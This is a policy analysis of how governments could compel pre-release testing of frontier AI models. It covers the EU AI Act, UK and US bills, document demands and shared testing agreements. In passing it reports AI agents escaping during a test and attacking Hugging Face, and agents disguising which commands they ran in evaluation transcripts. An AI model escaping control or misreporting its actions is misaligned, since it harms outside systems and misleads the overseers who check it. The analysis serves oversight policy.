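Legislators need to define which models the right covers. They often use the amount of computation that went into training, because the developer knows that figure before any testing. But it is an imperfect guide to danger. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, the newest models got much further without extra training when they could use more than a million tokens. A threshold based on ability would track danger better, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the right to test it applied.

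The law also has to specify when the duty begins. If it begins at release, a developer can use a model inside the company for months before any official sees it. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 did so during a test, with no customer involved.

A legal right to access might achieve little if the law doesn't specify the kind of access, because a developer could comply by giving the tester an ordinary customer account. To be as useful as the best voluntary arrangements, a statute would have to cover the model's full written reasoning and versions of the model with reduced safeguards.

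Suppose a developer plans to launch on 1 June and the law gives the tester 30 days. If the version it hands over on 2 May cannot use software tools properly, as happened with o1, the tester may spend half its time working around the faults. The 30 days should therefore start only once the tester has working access. The law should also protect developers by setting the tester a deadline, because a slow tester could otherwise delay a launch indefinitely.

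Confidentiality rules have to protect trade secrets without suppressing unwelcome results. The penalty for refusing a test has to exceed what a company would earn by launching an untested model. Companies also need a way to appeal against unreasonable demands, but if an appeal suspends the duty to allow testing, a developer can launch on schedule without the test while the case is in court.

Finally, the law has to specify what happens when a model does badly in testing. A government can have the right to test a model without the power to stop its release, and vice versa.

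### The European Union's power

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the right to test general-purpose models. The Act sets stricter duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do this to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough to tell. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

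The Act lets the Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model. If the Office still wants access, it sends a request stating the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine. The Commission can ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

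Article 92 does not mention weights or versions with reduced safeguards. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include both, but a developer could dispute that, and no court has ruled on it.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing, provided they are independent of AI developers. This helps if its own office lacks specialists in a field such as virology. It is less clear whether an evaluator would count as independent if it has never taken a developer's money but needs access to that developer's next model. If such evaluators qualify, the Commission could end up relying on experts who themselves depend on developers for access.

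Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access, or ignores a measure under Article 93, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

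These articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

#### Does the power reach unreleased models?

The EU's AI Act probably does not give a legal right to test unreleased models. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use only for those purposes. A model goes on the market when its developer first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use, whether or not anyone pays.

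The Act can arguably be read more widely. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Developers must also assess systemic risks during development. It would be odd if these duties applied before launch but the Commission could not check compliance until afterwards. The Act's preamble also suggests that a model counts as being on the market if a developer uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product it sells. But the exclusion for development is explicit, and a developer would have a strong case in court against a demand for an unreleased model.

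The Commission could therefore do much of what AISI does after a launch, backed by fines, but it has no clear right to the pre-release access that AISI and CAISI get by consent. The timing matters because developers replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A three-month evaluation of GPT-6 Astra that began at launch would have ended after its successor was released.

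No evaluation under Article 92 seems to be public. The power was four months old in December 2026, and the Act does not require the Commission to announce each test, so an evaluation may be under way. It is too early to say how willingly developers will comply, or whether the Commission will fine those that don't.

### Britain's committee and its cyber bill

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to go further than the EU. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The committee's report, published on 18 November 2026, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

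Under the committee's plan, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A new regulator could require outside verification, pause dangerous training or tests, and delay or ban a launch. The duties would apply during development. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment, even if the developer called the upgrade minor or the launch experimental.

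AISI would supply evidence, ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would let its scientists go on working closely with a company's engineers while the regulator handled refusals and penalties.

But under the committee's plan, a harsh AISI report might stop a launch rather than just embarrass the developer, as it does today. Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies were less willing to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more. A developer with a launch at stake would likewise push AISI harder over a borderline result, even if it could no longer cut off access.

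A statutory right to test models would not make AISI independent of ministers, who would still control its budget and want investment from the developers whose models it tests. In the United States, such a right would not have brought back the reports that the White House told CAISI to stop publishing.

#### What the clause of October 2026 would do

The government took a much smaller step on 19 October, when it tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health. Descriptions of the amendment differ on the point that matters most to AISI.

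Smith, who gives the broadest reading, writes that the government could inspect companies, test their systems, make developers test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The bill could cover a model's developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used the model.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the narrower purpose of helping the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The government would then consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. Miller's opinion piece on the bill, *Cyber security*, also describes a power to gather information, which applies when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. Miller, whose company HelmGuard uses such agents, thinks this doesn't go far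 enough because reporting near misses would be voluntary.

These accounts may be compatible, since officials investigating an incident might well need to inspect a company and test its model. But none of the accounts describes a right to test a model before its release. Even on Smith's reading, the bill covers a developer because an essential service uses its model, and an essential service can't use a model that nobody outside the company has received. The clause would therefore probably not have given AISI a right to test Mythos 5.1.

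MPs have also had trouble establishing what the clause would cover. According to Miller, when Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example, he said he might have to write to her.

Some peers wanted to give AISI statutory powers. According to UK Parliament papers, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled an amendment that refers to a new clause headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, prompted partly by the July escape. It also reports that the government was resisting Lord Birt's proposal for a single cyber regulator. Nothing in Miller's description of the clause that reached MPs suggests that AISI got such powers.

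The Lords added the AI clause, and the Commons has since debated the bill with it included. On 1 December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming". Even after it passes, no one will know how far the power extends until ministers write the secondary legislation.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. With such a power but no right to test, Britain would be in the same position as the US Commerce Department in June, able to shut off a model but not to insist on testing it. Later in September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit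 him to any of them.

### Testing models made abroad

The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies beyond Britain's jurisdiction make most of the advanced models. Parliament can still set conditions for selling in Britain. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that the country "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

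The EU relies on the same kind of leverage. Its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative inside the EU. But a developer can decline to sell there. The EU market is several times the size of the British one, so a company that would accept a test to sell in the EU might not accept a separate one to sell in Britain.

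Some companies already hold models back. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction. However, Britain had no compulsory model testing when those delays occurred, so testing cannot explain its 7%. The EU's higher figure could reflect European rules on privacy or competition as easily as the AI Act. The research therefore does not show how much more withholding a testing law would cause.

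A country that loses access to a model also loses its defensive uses. In October researchers using OpenAI's tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October to protect themselves, AFP reported. Defenders without such tools could still install a fix once one existed, but they would find fewer flaws in their own systems.

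AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 is one of the cases a law would have helped least, though people arguing for a law often cite it first. Anthropic offered the model only to US organisations, so a duty that began when a company supplied a model in Britain would not have applied, and neither would the EU's duty. Parliament could instead require any company with British customers to submit all its models, including those it sells only in other countries. Under that law, Anthropic would have had to weigh the British market against its relations with the US administration.

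British MPs had already pointed to this problem in July, when the Commons science committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A testing law would not solve that problem. It would work best against a developer that wants to sell in Britain and has its own government's permission, but would prefer to avoid the test. Google came fairly close to that description when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had received it.

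### American proposals and state laws

The US government has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers because they are American. So far it has chosen voluntary review, most recently in Executive Order 14409, but several proposals would make testing compulsory.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data, weights and training details. This is far deeper access than the EU's Act spells out.

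Under the bill, a developer would have to take part in the programme before deploying a covered model, but would not have to pass a test. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, and the developer could then release the model. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which might add a power to block releases.

The penalty is at least $1 million for each day of violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so if the government imposed only the minimum, the company could treat the fine as a modest cost of launching early. The EU ties its fines to a percentage of turnover, which keeps up better with fast-growing companies.

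The bill would do little for CAISI, which belongs to a different department and would still need developers' consent. A separate bill from Jay Obernolte would write CAISI into law, making it harder to abolish, but that would not by itself oblige developers to give it anything.

#### The developers' own plans

OpenAI's blueprint for legislation would make testing compulsory but would not let the government block a release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Anthropic's framework would let the government stop a launch. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation that include testing and auditing, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

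Both companies already submit models for testing, so a legal duty would burden them less than a rival that doesn't. This is a reason to look closely at the details of their proposals, though it doesn't make the proposals bad.

The deadline in OpenAI's plan addresses a serious objection, that a small tester would delay releases. Anthropic and OpenAI released five models between 1 and 22 September 2026. If each had needed a 30-day test before launch, all five would have been in testing at once in the last week of August, along with any from Google, Meta or xAI. CAISI could not have examined them all thoroughly on its small budget. The developers would have had to wait or, if there had been a deadline, would have released some of the models after a superficial test or none.

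A hurried test might be worse than no test if the public took it for approval. It would also suit a developer that wanted to claim it had complied. The law could reduce this risk by letting the tester choose which models to examine, so that staff need not leave a new flagship to test a minor upgrade. It could also require the tester to say publicly when it had not finished. Extra funding would help too, because AISI could run more tests with it than with a broader legal power that it had no staff to use.

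Whether the government should be able to block a launch is a harder choice. If it can't, a developer can read an alarming report and release the model the next day, as Anthropic reportedly did after AISI found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But officials with that power have to decide how much risk is acceptable on evidence that is often ambiguous, and a mistake in either direction is harmful. An institute would also find it much harder to admit that it does not know the answer if doing so held up a product worth billions than if its only job were to test.

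#### What states require instead

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but neither law gives the state a right to test them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report with each new model. These developers must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

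These laws make it riskier for a company to misdescribe its own tests, but they leave the testing to the company. A state official who doubted a developer's claim that its model could not help a novice make a pathogen would have no right to test the model.

The main schemes differ most on timing and on what happens after a bad result:

| | EU AI Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Commons committee's plan | UK cyber bill clause |
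|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models on the EU market | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Designated high-risk systems | AI agents involved in cyber incidents |
| When the power applies | After release, on the likelier reading | Before release | From development onwards | After an incident |
| Access | Interfaces and other technical means, including source code | Code, training data, weights and training details | "Meaningful access" for independent evaluators | Information; also inspection and tests, on Smith's reading |
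| Enforcement | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines of at least $1 million a day | Orders to pause, delay or suspend | Sanctions, on Smith's reading |
| Can a bad result stop a release? | Not beforehand, but the Commission can have the model withdrawn | No | Yes | Apparently not |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the committee's plan are the only two in the table that clearly reach models before release, and neither is law.

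### The case for staying voluntary

The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that consent has produced access no law is likely to match. The clearest example is OpenAI's long collaboration with AISI on biological safeguards. A law could require OpenAI to hand over its models, but it would be hard to require the informal help that engineers can offer, such as mentioning on a call that the testers are looking in the wrong place.

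Compulsion might end such help. Once a finding can lead to a fine or a blocked launch, a developer's lawyers will want to approve what its engineers say. Developers might supply only what the law lists, and only on the last permitted day. Nobody has good evidence on how much this would happen with AI. In Gujarat, the pollution audits were compulsory throughout and became much more accurate when the auditors' incentives changed, so compulsory testing can still produce useful findings. But testing an unreleased model requires more help from its developer than measuring chimney smoke requires from a factory.

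Voluntary terms are also quicker to change than legislation. AISI's cyber tests in 2026 bore little resemblance to those of 2024, and if Parliament had written a definition in 2024, it might already exclude the model versions that testers most need. The EU's Act partly guards against this by letting the Commission amend the computing threshold, but that still takes longer than a conversation between two technical teams.

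Supporters of voluntary testing can also cite AISI's record. AISI lost early access to at least one important model in 2026, but most likely because the US government objected, and a British statute could not have overruled those objections. It also published severe findings about Anthropic and OpenAI while it needed both companies' consent. If dependence on developers has not visibly softened AISI's reports, legislators would risk good cooperation to fix a problem nobody has shown to exist.

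This is a strong case against replacing cooperation with a list of legal duties, but a much weaker one against a legal power that the government holds in reserve. The institute could continue to negotiate access and use the law only if a developer refused, delivered a model too late to test or supplied one that did not work. Little would change for companies that already cooperate. Similarly, the EU's AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it sends a formal request.

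A reserve power would also reduce the temptation to soften findings, even though developers could still withdraw any access the law did not guarantee. In the earlier model, with *d* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, a candid report had to be worth 2.8 times as much as a softened one to justify the risk of a reprisal. If the law guaranteed enough access for the institute to keep producing 80% of the value of a softened report after a reprisal, that threshold would fall to about 1.36.

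The case for voluntary access also depends on every important developer continuing to agree. The companies that cooperate most readily are probably not the ones whose models most need an outside check, and a new developer with dangerous technology and little concern for its reputation could refuse without legal penalty. It could then launch its model within days, before Parliament or Congress could pass a law, which would take months.

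## Powers to demand documents and testimony

A government with no right to test a model may still be able to make the developer hand over information it already has about that model. In the second half of 2026, authorities in Brussels and Washington used such powers to demand safety evidence from AI developers.

The law gives the power to demand documents and testimony to particular bodies for particular purposes. A consumer protection agency, for example, can investigate how a company treats its customers but not unrelated matters. The agency sends the company a list of questions to answer and documents to produce by a deadline. The company can negotiate over the list, withhold its lawyers' advice or formally object. If it still refuses, an American agency generally has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company risks serious penalties only if it then defies the court. Good lawyers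 can extend a three-week deadline to several months.

On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and it planned to make senior executives testify.

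### Records without a working model

A demand for documents can produce the developer's test results, logs and internal messages, while testimony can add sworn answers about why managers made a decision. Testing a model cannot reveal some of this information. For example, an institute could examine a model for months without learning that the company's safety staff had asked for a delay and been overruled.

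But documents don't let anyone run new tests on a model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, as Senator Josh Hawley complained in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. They could reconstruct what the agents had done, but could not test whether that model would do it again under different instructions. Anthropic, by contrast, could replay Mythos 5's attack because it had the model.

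Records can also be incomplete or false, and demanding them can't produce results for tests a company never ran. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran, though METR called this small-scale. A company could hand over such logs in good faith and still mislead the authorities.

An agency might argue that a model's weights are electronic records. A developer would almost certainly challenge that argument in court, and would probably release the model before a judge ruled.

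### The powers that exist

#### Requests under the EU's AI Act

Article 91 lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check compliance. A request must state its legal basis, purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since the 29th fell on the weekend when the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, posted about the requests on LinkedIn. The office asked more than 30 companies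 about copyright and training data, and asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after launch.

According to a Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* without independently verifying it. If the report is right, officials thought only a formal request would fill the gaps left by the companies' voluntary cooperation.

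The formal requests also left gaps. The companies answered, but on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had received the incident reports that the Act requires but still had no overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing.

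Article 91 may not help with a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase unless the model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers dispute even that exception. On either view, a developer that keeps its unreleased model contained is unlikely to face an Article 91 request before launch.

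#### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer written questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC uses these orders to study industries, and in January 2024 it sent them to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about investments and partnerships in AI. Its staff published their report a year later. An inquiry at that pace would be too slow to address concerns about a model due for release the next month.

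The FTC chose civil investigative demands for its 2026 inquiry, which it uses to gather evidence ahead of possible litigation. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had opened the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The demands therefore took at least twelve weeks to go out. Because the inquiry is about consumer protection, it may well establish whether OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards, but it is much less likely to establish whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

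#### Congress

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony on almost any subject they might legislate about, including unreleased models. If a company defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the company for prosecution or, in some cases, ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Either process can take many months.

Most congressional inquiries begin with a letter, which a company can answer selectively. House members asked OpenAI for internal logs of the Hugging Face incident by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own inquiry on 9 September. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers and records by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He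 relied heavily on METR's findings to decide what to ask about, and METR had no power to demand more documents itself, which suggests that testers and legislators can help each other.

Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to the report it had already published, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

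#### The Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to giving American officials early warning of new models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry and gather information from it for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the initial reporting thresholds as more than 10²⁶ training operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on genetic sequences. The second threshold was lower because a small biological model can be dangerous.

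This was a standing duty, so officials did not have to know that a model existed before asking about it. The reports went to the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, which was still working on a rule for regular reporting when Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. That left the Act in place, so a later president could revive the duty as long as Congress keeps renewing the powers behind it.

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force announced what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately. Officials would then learn when a model had done something wrong, but not how a model with no reported incidents scored in the developer's tests.

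| Power | Can it reach an unreleased model? | Could AISI or CAISI use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 request | Only if the model escapes and affects the EU market, on the Commission official's reading | No |
| FTC section 6(b) order | Yes, within the FTC's remit | No, though CAISI could suggest questions |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes, as part of an investigation | No, though CAISI could suggest questions |
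| Congressional subpoena | Yes | No, though either could brief a committee |
| Defense Production Act reports | Yes, until January 2025 | CAISI's parent department received them |

Britain has no equivalent power that AISI could use. Commons committees can summon witnesses but have no practical way to compel an executive in California to appear, and the cyber bill's power to demand information would apply only after an incident.

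### A refusal, step by step

Suppose an American developer plans to launch a model on 1 June and tells CAISI on 1 May that it will not supply the model before launch. CAISI alerts the FTC. The developer has already advertised the model as safe, which gives the FTC grounds to ask about it, and the agency sends a narrow demand on 8 May. That would be much faster than the FTC moved in its 2026 inquiry.

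If the FTC allows 22 days, as Hawley did, the answers are due on 30 May, two days before the launch. If the developer is a week late, as OpenAI was with the House members, they arrive on 6 June. The developer can also petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand, which suspends the deadline for the disputed parts. If the answers raise further questions, the FTC will have to ask them after the launch. The AI Office sent its follow-up questions 74 days after its first requests. At that pace, the FTC would send its own on 21 July, seven weeks after the launch.

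Suppose, though, that the developer answers fully and on time. The demand might produce the following:

| What CAISI wants to know | What the documents show | What remains unknown on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model attack a company network? | It succeeded in three of ten attempts, with a limit of one million tokens | How it would do with 100 million tokens |
| Can it help a novice make a pathogen? | The company postponed its study | The answer |
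| Do its safeguards hold? | They withstood every jailbreak the company tried | Whether they would withstand CAISI's |
| Is this the version going on sale? | The company tested a version from April | Whether changes made in May matter |
| Why did the company refuse? | A manager wrote that CAISI's last report had hurt sales | What managers said but did not write down |

CAISI would know far more than it did on 1 May, but it still could not say how dangerous the model was. It could warn other agencies that nobody had finished the biology study, and it would know where to start once it could test the public version.

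Timing is the easiest of these problems to reduce. An agency could prepare a short standard demand in advance, limited to the results and conditions of each test, a list of model versions and any cancelled tests. A developer that keeps good records could answer in a week.

### Why an unused power can still help

The last row of that table matters most for softening. Publicity does little to deter discreet reprisals, such as delivering a model late, because outsiders cannot prove the motive. An agency with the power to demand documents and testimony could obtain internal messages that might prove it, and could require executives to explain the delay under oath. That possibility should make such reprisals less attractive, even if no agency ever sends a demand.

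A power to demand documents would also reduce what a developer gains by refusing access, which otherwise keeps most of the facts inside the company until launch. A company that refused might have to disclose its worst internal results without a tester's help in interpreting them, and pay lawyers to review thousands of messages. It might then find it easier to let CAISI run its tests.

A power to demand documents also means the tester loses less if the developer withdraws access. In the earlier model of withdrawal, if documents preserved 30% of the value of a softened report after a reprisal, the threshold for candour would fall from 2.8 to about 2.3. A right to test would lower it much further.

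These powers work only if developers believe that somebody will use them when a tester is refused. At present, neither AISI nor CAISI can count on that. The AI Act offers a useful precedent. Its scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to send a request under Article 91 when the panel needs information for its work. A law could let AISI or CAISI ask a regulator in the same way, and require the regulator to give reasons if it declined, without turning the institute into an enforcement agency.

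### What compulsion costs

A company that expects to hand over its records has a reason to keep fewer of them. Staff may discuss a worrying result by phone, or a manager may decide against a test whose result could look bad in court. American companies already have lawyers commission investigations of data breaches so that they can claim legal privilege over the findings, and developers could do the same with safety tests. On its own, a power to demand documents gives careless companies an advantage over those that test thoroughly and write everything down. The law can limit these problems by specifying which tests companies must run and which records they must keep.

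Demands for documents and testimony could also make developers less candid with testers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry also covers METR, and Curi reports that the agency plans to send demands to outside AI organisations. An engineer who informally tells an evaluator that a safeguard is weak might now worry that the evaluator's notes will be used in a lawsuit. CAISI faces a similar problem even if nobody demands its files, because a company's own emails to CAISI could be evidence. A rule could protect these conversations by barring agencies from using what developers tell a testing institute as evidence against those developers, but it should not also shield facts recorded elsewhere.

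Officials can also choose their targets for political reasons. Ferguson co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, and the administration has feuded openly with Anthropic. There is no good evidence that the FTC singled Anthropic out, since it also sent demands to OpenAI. Still, a 50-page demand is costly to answer even if the investigation ends without action. In Europe, politics may discourage officials from using their powers. Formal EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, but they might worsen tensions with Trump, who accuses the EU of targeting American companies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

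### Routine reporting as an alternative

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a less adversarial arrangement in which developers routinely report safety information. Developers would give governments details of current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power, data and methods used. They would share safety test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards with governments, other participating developers and independent experts.

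Only developers that contribute reports would receive other developers' reports. This gives companies a reason to join, but probably a weaker one for the company with the most advanced model, which has the most to reveal and the least to learn. Yet that company's reports would be the most useful to a tester.

The proposal suits the institutes better than any of the compulsory powers. Kolt and colleagues name both AISI and CAISI, under their earlier names, as possible recipients, so the information could go to people who know how to interpret it. Because reports would cover upcoming training runs, an institute could learn about a model months before launch and have time to prepare its tests. Engineers might also describe a near miss more frankly to a scientist than to an investigator.

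Reporting that depends on a developer's goodwill has the same weakness as access that depends on it, since a developer angry about a harsh finding could start sending less detailed reports. California's law tries to address this by giving public bodies a role in verifying what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, supports this approach but says the state still needs to strengthen its means of evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

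Routine reports and formal demands would work better together. An institute would learn from the reports which models were coming and what the developer had found, and a regulator could send a short demand if the reports stopped arriving or left out a test the institute had expected.

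## Agreements that bind several developers, and terms that protect findings

A government without the right to test models or demand documents can still write better agreements. It can ask several developers to accept the same terms, which makes it harder for any one of them to withdraw. It can also add clauses that limit what a developer can do about an unwelcome report.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

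If one developer leaves a testing scheme while its rivals stay, customers will ask why its model is the only one without a government test, and ministers can criticise one company more easily than a whole industry. Nobody has much reason to single out a developer for leaving if most of its rivals have already left.

The illustration below, with numbers invented for this reference, shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of five developers loses 3 units per release by testing, through staff time, delay and possible embarrassment. A developer that stays out loses 1.5 units for every other developer that stays in.

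| Other developers in the scheme | Cost of being tested | Cost of staying out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | Stay in |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | Stay in |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | No difference |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Leave |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | Leave |

When all five developers take part, one that left would save 3 and lose 6, so they all stay. If one left anyway, perhaps because its home government insisted, each of the other four would still save 3 but lose 4.5 by leaving too, so the scheme would survive. But if three left, each of the remaining two could save 3 by leaving and lose only 1.5, so one of them would leave, and the last would then have no reason to stay.

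The same numbers make the scheme hard to start, because no developer gains by signing first. An institute could avoid this problem with an agreement that takes effect only once four developers have signed, so that none is bound without at least three others.

Wide participation also lets a tester be more candid. Suppose a developer expects its next test to do it 3 units of harm, and a harsh report raises that to 5. If four other developers are in the scheme, it still stays, because leaving would do it 6 units of harm, but if there are only three others, leaving would do it 4.5, so it leaves. In the earlier model of softening, *q*, the chance of losing access after a candid report, should therefore fall as more developers take part.

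How far it would fall in practice is uncertain. Google suffered little for launching Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had received it, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had already submitted models before release, so the penalty for staying out may be well below 1.5. The penalty also applies only if outsiders notice, and they may not if a developer merely delivers its model late.

Shared terms also create a new danger that developers will act together. If four of the five left at the same time, each would save 3 and lose 1.5, and if all five left, each would lose nothing and still save 3. An institute could refuse a single developer that demanded a veto over reports, but if all five demanded one together, it would have to give way or have no unreleased models to test. If developers had to give a year's notice before leaving, and the notice also covered any model they had begun to train, the government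 would have time to respond, with legislation if necessary.

### Separate agreements and shared duties

CAISI has five separate agreements with developers. Each company can renegotiate alone, and because the texts are unpublished, its rivals cannot tell whether it got easier terms. A shared agreement would have a single published text with the same duties for everyone, and no developer could get an exemption unless all of them did.

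A shared agreement achieves little if its wording is loose. The phrase "as appropriate" in the Seoul commitments, for example, let each company decide how much to take outside evaluations into account.

METR, the non-profit tester, has come closer to common terms in practice. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, during the same assessment period. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they "had no editorial control" over the public report, according to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also stated publicly that,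 except where the report noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

This is evidence that four rival developers will accept the same exercise. A government tester could copy the statement on redactions now. But it was a pilot, and xAI and Microsoft, which both have agreements with CAISI, did not take part.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a common text with President Trump. Microsoft did not sign. The press called the text both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* shows that the two names refer to one document.

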